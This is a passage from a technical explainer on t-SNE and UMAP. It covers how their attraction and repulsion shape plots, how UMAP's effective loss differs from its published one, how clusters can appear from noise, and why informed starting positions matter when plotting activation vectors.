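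For a given neighbour weight, the pull is proportional to $d/(1+d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance on the page. This expression peaks at 0.5 at a distance of 1, then falls to 0.1 at 10 and 0.05 at 20. Because the pull fades with distance, the loss has many local minima, arrangements that no small move can improve. Suppose that early in a run half of the weekday dots end up on one side of the months and half on the other. The pull between the halves is weak because they are far apart, and they would have to pass through the months, which repel them strongly, to reunite. The run can end with two weekday islands even though the neighbour weights link them. Other minima differ only by a rotation or reflection, which is harmless because the loss depends only on distances between dots. Islands that are far apart also affect each other so little that many ways of arranging them have almost the same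 loss.

### Early exaggeration

Programs reduce the risk of such broken clusters with early exaggeration, which usually multiplies the attraction by 12 for the first 250 rounds. The dots typically start in a tiny patch, where every closeness is almost 1 and the pull between two linked dots grows in proportion to their distance. The extra attraction keeps the plot small while linked dots move together. Once it ends, repulsion expands the plot and opens gaps. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) reproduces a run on images of handwritten digits in which the plot hardly changed after round 500.

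Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, give a loss whose gradient the exaggerated steps follow, although *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) cautions that these steps need not follow the gradient of any function. Their loss is the t-SNE loss with $\log Z$ divided by the exaggeration factor, so exaggeration by 12 is the same as running t-SNE with a twelfth of its repulsion, apart from the size of the steps. Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022), in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning*, found that close approximations of t-SNE split clusters into fragments when run without the exaggeration phase.

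### The loss UMAP publishes and the loss it lowers

UMAP drops the sum $Z$. In place of one comparison between two tables of proportions, the published loss, a cross-entropy, treats each pair separately:

$$-\sum_{i,j} \left[\, w_{ij} \log c_{ij} + (1 - w_{ij}) \log (1 - c_{ij}) \,\right]$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is UMAP's neighbour weight. The first term attracts and the second repels. UMAP's closeness is $1/(1 + a d^{2b})$, a slight variation on t-SNE's, with $a$ about 1.6 and $b$ about 0.9 by default. If two dimensions allowed it, the best plot would give every pair a closeness equal to its neighbour weight.

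A dataset of 70,000 points has about 2.4 billion pairs. Nearly all of them have a neighbour weight of zero, and under UMAP's loss function each of these should repel at full strength. UMAP's code samples these repulsions instead of computing them all. In every round, it visits each link of the neighbour graph with a probability equal to the link's weight and pulls the two dots together. After each pull, it picks $m$ dots at random from the whole dataset (five by default) and pushes one end of the link away from them.

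Damrich and Hamprecht worked out what this does on average. Let $d_i$ be the sum of point $i$'s neighbour weights. Dot $i$ gets about $m d_i$ random pushes per round, so it is pushed away from any particular dot among the $n$ about $m d_i / n$ times. The published loss calls for two pushes, because the code pulls on each link twice, once from each end. The repulsion is thus only $m d_i / 2n$ of the stated amount. These average forces do not correspond to any loss function, but they do if the random dot also moves away, a change that made no qualitative difference to the plots. The loss that the code lowers is then

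$$-\sum_{i,j} \left[\, w_{ij} \log c_{ij} + \frac{m(d_i + d_j)}{2n} \log (1 - c_{ij}) \,\right]$$

Since $d_i$ is typically close to $\log_2 k$, the repulsion is about $m \log_2(k)/n$ times as strong as in the published loss, which is the factor Damrich and colleagues give. For 70,000 points and the default settings, this factor is 0.00028. Böhm and colleagues quote half this value, which fits the original code, where only one of the two dots moves. The factor shrinks as the number of points grows, and would be about 0.00002 for a million feature directions.

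Damrich and Hamprecht checked the derivation on cells from the worm *C. elegans*. The loss computed from the sampled pairs matched their formula almost perfectly, while the published loss was about a hundred times higher and rose for much of the run. Böhm and colleagues tested the same idea by writing a version of UMAP that computes every repulsive force. On 70,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, this version produced a plot like ordinary UMAP's when they multiplied the repulsion by 0.0001. With the full repulsion, it pushed the dots too far apart and needed a form of early exaggeration to produce a meaningful plot. *ibUMAP* (2026), a recent paper on scaling up the layout step, treats the mismatch between the published loss and the code as established.

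### Why little survives beyond the neighbour graph

For a single pair, the effective loss is lowest when the closeness on the page is

$$c^*_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij} + m(d_i + d_j)/2n}$$

The three neighbours from the earlier example have weights 1, 0.48 and 0.11. Under the published loss, these weights would also be the target closenesses. Under the effective loss, with 70,000 points, the targets are 0.9997, 0.9994 and 0.9975. Every linked pair has a target of almost 1 and every unlinked pair a target of 0, so the plot can reflect little more than whether two points are linked.

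To test this, Damrich and Hamprecht inverted the weights of the worm data, so that each cell's most distant listed neighbour got the highest weight and its nearest the lowest. The plot looked much the same, and if anything better. Böhm and colleagues gave two points a fixed weight if either was among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and zero otherwise. On the MNIST digits, the UMAP plot changed little and the t-SNE plot was almost identical to the standard one.

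A target of 1 for every link also makes UMAP contract shapes. Damrich and Hamprecht sampled 1,000 points from a flat ring with a visible width and gave UMAP these two-dimensional points as both the data and the starting positions. UMAP could have reproduced the data perfectly by leaving every point in place, but it contracted the ring's width almost to a line. Minimizing the published loss would not have preserved the ring either. That loss was 136,329 for the original ring, 70,235 for the contracted one and 62,959 for a layout in which all points are infinitely far apart.

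The same squeezing affected real cells. In the UMAP plot of the worm data, seam cells formed a thin strand, although they clearly vary in two dimensions in a PCA plot. A strand of activation vectors in a UMAP plot is therefore weak evidence that the vectors lie along a curve. The effect is milder in small datasets because the repulsion is stronger. With 1,000 points, the weakest of the three example links would have a target of 0.85.

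### A spectrum from continuous shapes to islands

If UMAP differs from t-SNE because its repulsion is weaker, then t-SNE with stronger attraction should look like UMAP. Böhm and colleagues tested this by keeping the exaggeration on for the whole run, with a factor $\rho$ that equals 1 in ordinary t-SNE.

On the MNIST images, reduced to 50 dimensions with PCA, ordinary t-SNE produced ten clusters, one for each digit, with little white space between them. At $\rho = 4$ the clusters shrank, leaving much more white space, and those of similar-looking digits moved together into two groups, 4/7/9 and 3/5/8. At $\rho = 30$ all the clusters were connected. Still higher values gave plots like those of Laplacian eigenmaps, an older method that minimises the weighted sum of squared distances between linked dots under a constraint that stops the plot from collapsing. The plots are similar because very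 strong attraction shrinks the t-SNE plot, and at small distances the attractive term $\log(1+d^2)$ is almost equal to $d^2$.

UMAP resembled t-SNE at $\rho = 4$. ForceAtlas2, a program for drawing networks in which the pull between linked dots grows with their distance, resembled t-SNE at $\rho = 30$. The team compared the pairwise distances in the plots using distance correlation, a statistic with a maximum of 1. At the best-matching $\rho$, the correlation was above 0.94 on the datasets they analysed. They warn that the placement of clusters can affect the statistic, and on one dataset it did not distinguish $\rho = 4$ from $\rho = 30$ although the plots looked different.

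Böhm and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on simulated data, drawing 1,000 points from each of 20 Gaussian clouds in 50 dimensions. The clouds lay along a line, each 6 standard deviations from the next. The layouts started from random positions without early exaggeration. At $\rho = 30$, the plot recovered the line, but the individual clouds almost vanished. At $\rho = 2$, the clouds were visible, but only pieces of the line remained. Ordinary t-SNE showed 20 separate islands in no meaningful order. The same trade-off appeared in 20,272 cells from lab-grown brain tissue, sampled at seven times over four months. Strong attraction made the development over time clearer, while strong repulsion made the cell clusters clearer.

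Strong attraction also reduces local accuracy. With $k$ set to 15, kNN recall on the MNIST images was 0.34 for ordinary t-SNE, 0.12 at $\rho = 4$ and 0.06 at $\rho = 30$. Recall fell in the same way on eight other datasets, and UMAP's recall was close to that of t-SNE at $\rho = 4$. This explains why t-SNE kept about three times as many of the ten nearest neighbours as UMAP did on the Wikipedia paragraphs.

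Damrich and colleagues explain the same difference through $Z$, the sum of all closeness values. In t-SNE, $Z$ can change during the run and typically ends at 50 to 100 times the number of points. UMAP's sampling effectively fixes it at $n(n-1)/2m$, which for 70,000 points is about 7,000 times the number of points. The sum can only come near this value if linked dots lie much closer together. By varying this constant, they moved smoothly from plots like t-SNE's to plots like UMAP's, and they recommend looking at several plots in this range before trusting a feature of any one of them.

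*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) goes further and places UMAP in the same family of methods as Laplacian eigenmaps. Its general formula replaces the attractive term with a squared distance, which is accurate only while linked dots are close together, and keeps repulsion as a separate term. The simulated clouds show how much repulsion can change the layout. Böhm and colleagues conclude that UMAP's compact clusters are a lucky side effect of sampling and do not follow from its mathematical theory, though they do not consider the plots themselves bad.

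### An attraction that can push

In all of these accounts, attraction brings linked dots together. Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, showed that in UMAP it often does the opposite at short range. One attractive update moves both dots along the line between them and changes their distance from $d$ to

$$|\,1 + 2\lambda f(d)\,|\; d, \qquad f(d) = -\frac{2ab\,d^{2b-2}}{1 + a\,d^{2b}}$$

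where $\lambda$ is the learning rate, the size of the steps. If $\lambda f(d)$ is between -1 and 0, the distance shrinks. Below -1, the dots overshoot, pass each other and end up farther apart than before. With the default $a$ and $b$ and a learning rate of 1, this happens at distances below 1.07. Two linked dots 3 units apart move to 1.9, but two that are 0.5 apart jump to 1.7.

UMAP avoids permanent jitter by lowering the learning rate to zero during the run, which moves the threshold towards zero as well. At a learning rate of 0.1, the dots that were 0.5 apart would end up 0.28 apart. When Islam and Fleischer kept the rate constant, the average distance between neighbours in the MNIST plot was 1.71 instead of 0.56, and the clusters became fuzzy. UMAP clusters are therefore crisp partly because the learning rate falls. Damrich and colleagues had blamed the fuzziness on repulsion, which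 grows without limit as two dots get closer and can throw a dot out of its cluster. Islam and Fleischer argue that attraction is equally responsible.

Adding a term that strengthens the weak long-range attraction made plots from different random starts more alike. The effect varied with the data and was small for a collection of newsgroup texts.

In a further experiment, Islam and Fleischer changed the two forces one at a time. Setting $b$ to 0.4 only in the repulsion made the existing clusters more compact. The same change in the attraction produced new structure inside the clusters and split some of them. They conclude that attraction governs whether clusters form and repulsion mostly governs how far apart they are, and they leave open whether every new cluster is meaningful. They describe the second change as stronger attraction, but by their formula it strengthens the pull only between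 dots less than about a third of a unit apart and weakens it at larger distances. The splits are then what we would expect from the spectrum of Böhm and colleagues, because less force holds the parts of a cluster together.

### The white gaps between groups

The width of the gaps between clusters depends on settings unrelated to the data. On the MNIST images, raising $\rho$ from 1 to 4 widened the gaps while the neighbour weights stayed the same. On 6,000 of these images, Böhm and colleagues raised the number of random pushes per pull in UMAP from 5 to 500 and then to 2,000. The plot grew, but the white space between clusters shrank, because ordinary repulsion is strongest between close dots and inflates the clusters. When Islam and Fleischer added a small constant to UMAP's repulsion coefficient, which makes a push that grows with distance, the clusters moved farther apart.

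The forces do not set the width of the gap between two groups that have no links to each other. Nothing pulls the groups together, and moving them farther apart always lowers the loss. Repulsion weakens with distance, so the groups drift apart more and more slowly, and the final gap depends on where they started and when the run stopped. *Large data limits and scaling laws for tSNE* (2024) notes that the repulsive part of the t-SNE loss falls without bound as the plot expands, so only attraction holds the plot together.

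A few links between groups may not be enough to close the gap between them in the picture. In the simulation with 20 clouds, few links joined each cloud to the next. Ordinary t-SNE left white space between adjacent clouds, while t-SNE with strong attraction drew a continuous band. The white space greatly exaggerates the separation in the original space, where two points from the same cloud are typically about 10 units apart and two points from adjacent clouds about 11.7.

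A white gap in a plot of activation vectors can mean that few neighbour links cross it. A gap can also split a well-linked group if the layout stopped in a poor local minimum. A researcher can distinguish these cases by counting the links that cross the gap in the neighbour graph, which the program has already computed. If the count is high, the gap is an error of the layout.

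## Clusters that are not in the data

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE draws separate islands for data that contain sufficiently separate clusters. But t-SNE can also draw convincing islands from random noise, so islands in a plot are not proof that the data contain clusters.

### What the theorems guarantee

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed the early exaggeration phase. They start from data whose points already belong to known clusters, and require every two points in the same cluster to have a neighbour weight of at least

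$$p_{ij} \ge \frac{1}{10\,n\,m}$$

where $n$ is the number of points in the dataset and $m$ the number in the cluster. A point's weights add up to $1/n$ on average. If it divided this total evenly among the members of its cluster, each would get about $1/(nm)$, so the condition demands at least a tenth of an even share for every pair.

The theorem also requires that all dots start in a square 0.02 wide, and that the exaggeration factor multiplied by the step size be large enough for the dots to contract but small enough that they don't overshoot. The usual settings, a factor of 12 and a step size of 200, meet the second condition for up to roughly 20,000 points. With more points, the dots contract more slowly.

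Under these conditions, each cluster shrinks exponentially fast on the page until its diameter is at most

$$c\,h\left(\alpha \sum_{j \text{ in other clusters}} p_{ij} + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the exaggeration factor, $h$ the step size and $c$ a constant. The sum is the total weight of a point's links to other clusters, so a cluster with almost no outside links becomes a tiny clump. The definition of a cluster is loose enough to include groupings that are clearly not clusters, but for those the bound is too large to be informative.

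Shrinking is not enough for a clustered plot, because two clusters could shrink to the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely with random starting positions. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled it out with high probability for data that meet two conditions:

- The points in a cluster are all roughly equally far apart. For some number $b$, no two of them have a squared distance below $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of $b$.
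- Any two points from different clusters have a squared distance of at least $(1 + \gamma \log n)$ times the larger of the two clusters' values of $b$.

The number $\gamma$ measures how much the distances within a cluster vary, and the theorem needs less separation between clusters when those distances vary less. The proof tracks the centre of each cluster in the plot. Random starting positions put the centres a small distance apart, each round moves them only slightly, and the clusters contract before the centres can meet. In the finished plot, every dot is at least twice as far from the dots in other clusters as from those in its own.

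The clusters do not need wide gaps between them. For Gaussian clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in $d$ dimensions, the theorem requires the centres to be about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, although a typical point lies $\sqrt{d}$ from its own centre. Suppose two such clusters in 768 dimensions have centres 20 apart. Squared distances average 1,536 within a cluster and 1,936 between clusters. The difference of 400 is about five times the typical variation in squared distances within a cluster, and t-SNE removes the part common to all the squared distances when it computes its weights. The unsquared distances are about 39 and 44, so the silhouette score in the original space is only 0.11.

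These conditions are far from those in everyday use. The theorem of Arora and colleagues requires an exaggeration factor well above $k^2\sqrt{n}\log n$, where $k$ is the number of clusters and $n$ is the number of points. For two clusters among 70,000 points, this threshold is about 11,800. Standard programs use a factor of 12 and partly make up the difference with larger steps.

The data often fail the conditions too. In *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) tested the conditions of both theorems on datasets with accepted clusters. In a standard synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, 92% of the pairs had a weight below Linderman and Steinerberger's minimum. At a perplexity of 30, nearly all of a point's weight goes to a few dozen neighbours, which leaves almost nothing for points at the other end of its crescent. The share of failing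 pairs was 23% for COIL20, a set of photographs of objects, and 48% for a set of handwritten digits. The sample of MNIST digits that Linderman and Steinerberger used as an example also failed. The separation condition of Arora and colleagues failed on all seven datasets they tested, for every value of $\gamma$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$.

Linderman and Steinerberger remark that their proof still works if each point has the minimum weight to somewhat more than half of the points in its cluster. The photographs may well meet this weaker condition, but the crescents cannot. t-SNE can also produce a good plot even when a condition fails. For example, it draws the ten MNIST digits as ten islands, and these theorems don't explain why.

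### Why the converse fails

Both theorems assume that the data are clustered and conclude that the plot will be too, so an algorithm that also drew islands for noise would satisfy them. Linderman and Steinerberger write that if clustered data produce $k$ islands at a high exaggeration factor and a small step size, the data contain exactly $k$ clusters. But this claim also assumes clustered data, and a reader of a plot usually doesn't know whether the data are clustered. Bergam and colleagues point out that the theorems don't establish when a clustered plot implies clustered data, and their impostor datasets show that a reader cannot tell from the plot how strong the clusters are.

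Linderman and Steinerberger showed that early exaggeration in t-SNE, with a large factor and small steps, behaves like spectral clustering, a family of algorithms that group points by repeatedly averaging over their links. They warn against treating agreement between t-SNE and spectral clustering as independent confirmation of the clusters. If both methods use the same neighbour weights, an accident in those weights can distort both results.

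### Islands drawn from noise

In 2016, Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson published the first widely read demonstration of false clusters, the interactive article *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, in the machine learning journal Distill. They drew 500 points from a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions, which has no clusters. The t-SNE plot of these points showed what they call "dramatic clusters" at a perplexity of 2, but one evenly filled cloud at a perplexity of 30.

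Two points in such data are typically about 14 units apart, and even a point's nearest neighbour is roughly 11 units away. Some points are slightly closer than others by chance. At a perplexity of 2, t-SNE gives nearly all the weight to each point's few chance neighbours, so the layout step pulls them into a clump.

Wattenberg and colleagues consider the t-SNE plot at perplexity 30 quite accurate. Points drawn from a Gaussian in 100 dimensions are spread almost evenly over a sphere, and the plot's even cloud conveys this better than a linear projection, which would show a dense middle and sparse edges.

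When data has no clusters, trying several settings and keeping the most striking plot selects for false ones. Wattenberg and colleagues note that someone tuning the perplexity to bring out structure might think they had found it at a perplexity of 2. The Topos Institute describes UMAP users doing the same thing, running the program with several values of n_neighbors and picking the output that looks best.

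UMAP has a similar weakness. Topos Institute quotes a warning from UMAP's inventors that "UMAP can tend to find manifold structure within the noise of a data set". This is probably because UMAP rescales the distances around each point, which makes the links between noise points as strong as those inside a real cluster.

### Where one new point would land

A higher perplexity removed the false clusters from the noise, but it does not remove every false gap. To find out where such gaps come from, Liu, Ma and Zhong (*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, 2025) studied how far a dot moves in the plot when its point moves slightly in the original space.

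In a PCA plot, the dot never moves farther than the point. With t-SNE or UMAP, a new run could move every dot, so Liu and colleagues freeze the finished plot, add one new point $x$ to the data, and look for the position $y$ on the page that minimises the part of the loss that depends on the new dot. For t-SNE this is

$$L(y; x) = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x)\, \log c(y, y_i) + \log Z(y)$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the neighbour weight between the new point and point $i$, $c(y, y_i)$ is the closeness of the new dot to dot $i$, and $Z(y)$ is the sum of all closeness values with the new dot included. The rule that sends each $x$ to its best $y$ is the leave-one-out map. It gives a position for every point of the original space, including places where the dataset has no points.

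The new dot goes to the point on the page where the loss $L$ is lowest. If $L$ has two minima of almost equal depth, a slight change in $x$ can make the other minimum the lower one, and the dot jumps across the page. Where the data are continuous, this jump splits points that belong together, but it does no harm where the data have a real gap, since there are no points there to separate.

All of this depends on the assumption that one extra point barely moves the other dots. Liu and colleagues tested it by running t-SNE on $n$ points, adding one point, and running it again with the first plot as the starting positions. They then divided the overall shift of the original dots by the overall size of the first plot. The averages over 20 trials were as follows:

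| Data | 1,000 points | 3,000 points | 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated Gaussian clusters | 0.068 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
| Simulated Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) | 0.074 | 0.043 | 0.033 |
| Neural network features of CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.039 |
| Single cells (IFNB) | 0.069 | 0.049 | 0.044 |

An error of 0.04 means that if the dots are typically 50 units from the centre of the plot, they typically move 2 units. The errors are small and mostly fall as the dataset grows, so freezing the dots is a reasonable approximation when the added point is an ordinary one.

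The test is deliberately mild, though. Because the second run starts from the first plot, the table shows that an existing arrangement survives the extra point. A fresh run from random positions could still produce a different one. An added point can also have the dominant influence that the assumption excludes, as the poison point of Bergam and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map still lacks a rigorous mathematical framework.

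### Overlapping groups pushed apart

Liu and colleagues sampled 500 points from two overlapping Gaussians in two dimensions. A two-dimensional t-SNE plot could have reproduced these points exactly, but at a perplexity of 50 it showed two clearly separated groups.

To see how this happened, the researchers moved a new point along the straight line from the centre of one Gaussian to the centre of the other and followed its dot. Near the midpoint, the landscape had two minima, one at each group. The dot was still with the first group when the point had covered 47% of the way, but had jumped across the gap to the second by 48%.

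In t-SNE, a dot cannot stay between two islands because the pull of each island weakens with distance. Suppose the islands are 20 units apart and a point has equal neighbour weights to both. Halfway between them, the two pulls on its dot cancel. If the dot moves one unit towards one island, the pull from that island rises from 0.099 to 0.110 and the pull from the other falls to 0.090, so the dot keeps moving the same way. If the pull grew with distance, as a spring's does, the dot would return to the middle.

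Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for t-SNE. They place the centres of the two groups on the page at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, far apart compared with the width of the groups. The new point has a weight of $p_0 + \varepsilon$ to each member of one group and $p_0 - \varepsilon$ to each member of the other, with $\varepsilon$ very small. Up to constant factors, the force on the new dot near the middle is

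$$\frac{(y_\parallel - y_\perp) + \varepsilon\,\theta}{\|\theta\|^2}$$

where $y_\parallel$ is the part of the dot's position along the line through the two centres and $y_\perp$ is the part at right angles to it. The force pulls the dot onto that line and, along it, away from the middle. The term with $\varepsilon$ decides the direction, so a tiny difference in weight sends the dot to one group or the other.

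The theorem assumes that the groups are already far apart in the plot, so it explains why the gap stays empty but not how it opened. Once a gap has opened, every point from the overlap has to go to one side. The data do come from two Gaussians, but many of the points could have come from either, and the plot makes their membership look certain. The researchers call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity.

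Zhong, one of the three researchers, connects the problem to a disputed UMAP plot of human genomes in which racial groups appear clearly separated. According to Topos Institute, people have circulated the plot online to support claims about "genetic racial groups". Zhong asks whether the separation is an artefact but does not test the plot. If UMAP treats mixed points as t-SNE does, it would place people with intermediate genomes with one cluster or another, hiding the continuity between groups. Liu and colleagues report similar discontinuities in other methods of this family.

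### One group broken into fragments

At a perplexity of 5, the same 500 points broke into many small pieces. The landscape for a new point now had many small valleys wherever the researchers placed the point. As they moved it at a constant speed from one centre to the other, its dot stayed in one valley and then hopped to the next. They call this hopping a fracture-inducing discontinuity. Dots collect in the valleys and look like small clusters. These clusters appear at arbitrary places, including inside a single Gaussian, so the plot shows the wrong number of groups.

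The fragments, like the clumps in the noise experiment, appear when the algorithm uses very few neighbours for each point. Raising the perplexity usually reduces them. In a dataset of 421 mouse embryonic stem cells, a perplexity of 3 produced many spurious sub-clusters and a perplexity of 25 produced far fewer. The plot at 25 also better preserved the distances from each cell to the nearest fifth of the others, with a typical correlation of 0.56 between distances in the original space and in the plot, up from 0.50 at a perplexity of 3.

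A very high perplexity can merge real clusters and lose fine detail. For the two overlapping Gaussians, increasing the perplexity from 5 to 50 removed the fragments but not the false gap between the groups.

### Ambiguous images in clean clusters

Liu and colleagues also looked for the false gap in a neural network. They ran photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories such as deer and truck, through ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and recorded its activation vectors. The t-SNE plot of these vectors showed well-separated clusters.

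The researchers measured how ambiguous each photograph was by the entropy of the classifier's output, which is high when the network divides its probability among several categories. Many images with high entropy still landed in clean clusters, where nothing marked them as ambiguous. Photographs whose dots would jump under a small change in the activation vector were often hard to classify by eye as well. According to Zhong, the ambiguous images lie at the edges of the clusters, so a cluster's outermost dots are the least trustworthy.

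In a further test, the team gave the network its usual test images along with photographs of textures, which belong to none of the ten categories. They plotted all the activation vectors together at a perplexity of 100. Some of the textures appeared in the compact clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles instead of in a group of their own. In the original space, these textures resembled both the CIFAR-10 images and the other textures, so their membership in those clusters was much less certain than it looks in the plot.

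The clusters are real in this case. The network had learned to tell the ten categories apart, so we would expect its activation vectors to form groups. But the groups look purer than they are. Someone who labelled an island "deer" after looking at a dozen of its dots could easily miss the textures inside it.

### Real clusters that t-SNE hides

t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that exist. Yang and colleagues found five datasets in which the neighbour weights had clear groups but the plots did not show them. To check the weights, they sorted the rows and columns of the weight table by cluster. In clustered data, most of the large weights then fall into square blocks along the diagonal, because most links stay within a cluster. All five tables had such blocks.

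Yang and colleagues ran t-SNE for 10,000 rounds, ten times the default, on five datasets. The smallest, Shuttle, has 58,000 points with 9 numbers each, in three large classes and four small ones. The others contain engine measurements, radar profiles of forests, a million cells, and 11 million simulated particle collisions. Shuttle, the engine data and the radar data each came out as a diamond full of tiny groups, with no major clusters. The cells formed nearly a single ball, and the collisions formed a tangle. The three diamonds hid the large clusters and showed small ones that a reader could mistake for the real structure.

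The team then tried to repair the plots of the three smallest datasets. Perplexities from 10 to 150 did not help, and neither did changes to the tail of the curve used to measure closeness on the page. They also tried two other optimisation methods, which often reached a lower loss. One of them reached the lowest t-SNE loss on all three datasets, but its plots still consisted of small pieces.

A different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed the clusters clearly. Yang and colleagues found that its plots had a higher, meaning worse, t-SNE loss than the t-SNE plots on all three datasets. Better optimisation can repair clusters that split because a run stopped in a poor local minimum, but here the t-SNE loss itself is lower for the plots without visible clusters.

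Yang and colleagues changed the perplexity, the tail and the optimiser, but did not test keeping the attraction strong for the whole run. Böhm and colleagues found that this pulls related groups together in MNIST plots but makes the plots less accurate locally, and it might do the same for the fragments of Shuttle's large classes. The evidence that the clusters exist also depends on the hand-assigned labels that Yang and colleagues used to sort the tables. The blocks in the sorted tables show that most links stay within the labelled groups, but a group whose links are mostly internal can still lie right next to another in the original space.

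## Continuous shapes torn apart

t-SNE and UMAP can also put white gaps in the middle of a single curve or surface. If a layer's activation vectors for the days of the week form a complete ring in the original space, the plot may show an open arc, separate pieces or a tangle.

### How a ring comes apart

The neighbour graph of a ring has only short links. If 1,000 vectors are evenly spaced around a ring and each is linked to its 14 nearest neighbours, seven on each side, no link spans even 1% of the ring. Opposite sides of the ring therefore never attract each other, and repulsion follows the same rule for all unlinked pairs. The overall shape comes out right only if hundreds of short pulls happen to fit together.

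Breaking the ring at one point in the plot barely lowers the kNN recall. Only the seven vectors on each side of the break lose neighbours, and together they lose 56 of the 14,000 entries in the neighbour lists, which leaves the recall at 0.996. The two ends may then stay apart, because the pull between distant dots is weak in both methods.

The data can also lack the links that would close the ring. If we remove 14 consecutive vectors from the example, the vectors at the edges of the gap have all 14 of their nearest neighbours on their own side, so no link crosses the gap. A gap covering 1.4% of the ring is therefore enough to cut it. One such gap turns the ring into an arc, and two split it into pieces that only repel each other. t-SNE programs usually link each vector to three times as many neighbours as the perplexity (90 at a perplexity of 30), but the links to the farthest neighbours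 have almost no weight.

A tear can arise in the neighbour graph, because the sample has few points along part of the shape, or in the layout, because the dots started in the wrong places.

### The noisy circle

Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, sampled 7,000 points from a circle and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one thousandth of the radius. They ran both methods with default settings, varying only the starting positions to isolate their effect.

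t-SNE drew a knot and UMAP drew a tangled web with several tears when they started from random positions. The neighbour graph was almost certainly connected. Among 7,000 random points on a circle, the widest chance gap is typically about nine times the average spacing, which is too narrow to cut every link when each point has about 15 neighbours. The layout step failed even though the links were there. After a random start, stretches of the circle form in different parts of the page and get stuck there, like the two halves of the weekday cluster in the earlier example.

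Kobak and Linderman then computed the starting positions from the data, using PCA for t-SNE and Laplacian eigenmaps, UMAP's default, for UMAP. With these informed starts, both methods produced the circle.

The test was easy for the informed starts because PCA and Laplacian eigenmaps each recovered the circle on their own, so the layout step only had to preserve it. A ring of activation vectors may not show up in the first two principal components at all, given how little of the variance these kept in the Wikipedia paragraph vectors.

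Laplacian eigenmaps uses the neighbour graph, so it can find a curved shape that PCA misses. But it may not help much with a ring inside one of several clusters. When de Bodt and colleagues applied it to the mouse brain cells, it collapsed the major cell classes almost to single points. If it did the same to a plot of weekdays, months and colours, all the weekday dots would start in nearly the same place, and the ring would have to form from scratch.

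### Does UMAP preserve global structure better?

The circle example came from a dispute about single-cell data. Becht and colleagues had argued in 2019 that UMAP preserves the global structure of such data better than t-SNE and gives more consistent results from run to run. Their t-SNE programs started from random positions, while their UMAP program started from Laplacian eigenmaps. Kobak and Linderman repeated the comparison on the same three datasets, of 320,000 to 820,000 cells, and added t-SNE started from PCA and UMAP started from random positions.

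They used the two measures of Becht and colleagues. The first three columns of numbers give the correlation between distances in the original space and in the plot. The last three measure how well the dots' coordinates in plots of random subsamples agree with those in the plot of the full data. Each dataset is named after the lead researcher who published it.

| Method and start | Distances: Samusik | Distances: Wong | Distances: Han | Agreement: Samusik | Agreement: Wong | Agreement: Han |
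|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Changing the starting positions made a much larger difference than switching between t-SNE and UMAP. With informed starting positions, UMAP preserved distances better in two datasets and t-SNE in one. With random ones, both did badly, and UMAP no longer placed the T cells together in the Samusik data. Kobak and Linderman conclude that there is no evidence that UMAP itself preserves global structure better than t-SNE, and that both should use informed starting positions by default.

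The agreement scores are high partly because PCA gives nearly the same starting positions for every large subsample, so the plots will resemble each other whether or not the arrangement is right. The distance columns are better evidence that informed starts improve the picture, but their best correlation for the Han data is only 0.30.

The older claim that UMAP often preserves global structure better than t-SNE still appears in *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods* (Zhang, Ding and Jin, 2026), which cites Becht and colleagues for it.

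### Shapes that no flat picture can hold

A ring, or any sheet that can be unrolled, fits in the plane without cuts or overlaps, so if a plot breaks one, the cause is the method, its settings or the sample. A sphere does not fit, because by the Borsuk-Ulam theorem every continuous map from a sphere to the plane sends at least one pair of opposite points to the same place. Any method must therefore either cut the sphere, which separates true neighbours, or lay one part over another, which creates false neighbours. PCA does the second, projecting the front and back of the sphere onto the same disc.

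A torus, the surface of a doughnut, has the same problem. It has two independent loops, one around the hole and one through it. *Understanding Differentiable Embeddings Through Differential and Integral Geometry* (2026) shows that UMAP cuts one of these loops and flattens the surface into a ring. The inner and outer edges of the ring are the same circle on the torus, but the picture doesn't show this.

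The paper also tests for tears that the method itself introduces by measuring how sharply the loss curves around a dot. Where the loss is nearly flat in some direction, a tiny change in the data can move the dot far, like the jumps that Liu and colleagues found between two overlapping groups. The team ran t-SNE, UMAP and MDS on five pairs of well-separated classes, each with three random seeds. The smallest curvature was at most 0.058 in all 30 t-SNE and UMAP runs and above 9.67 in every MDS run. So the jumps come from the way t-SNE and UMAP build a plot. They aren't proof of an error in these cases, because the classes really were separate. The paper calls the cut in the torus benign by the same measure, so the test can't be relied on to find such cuts.

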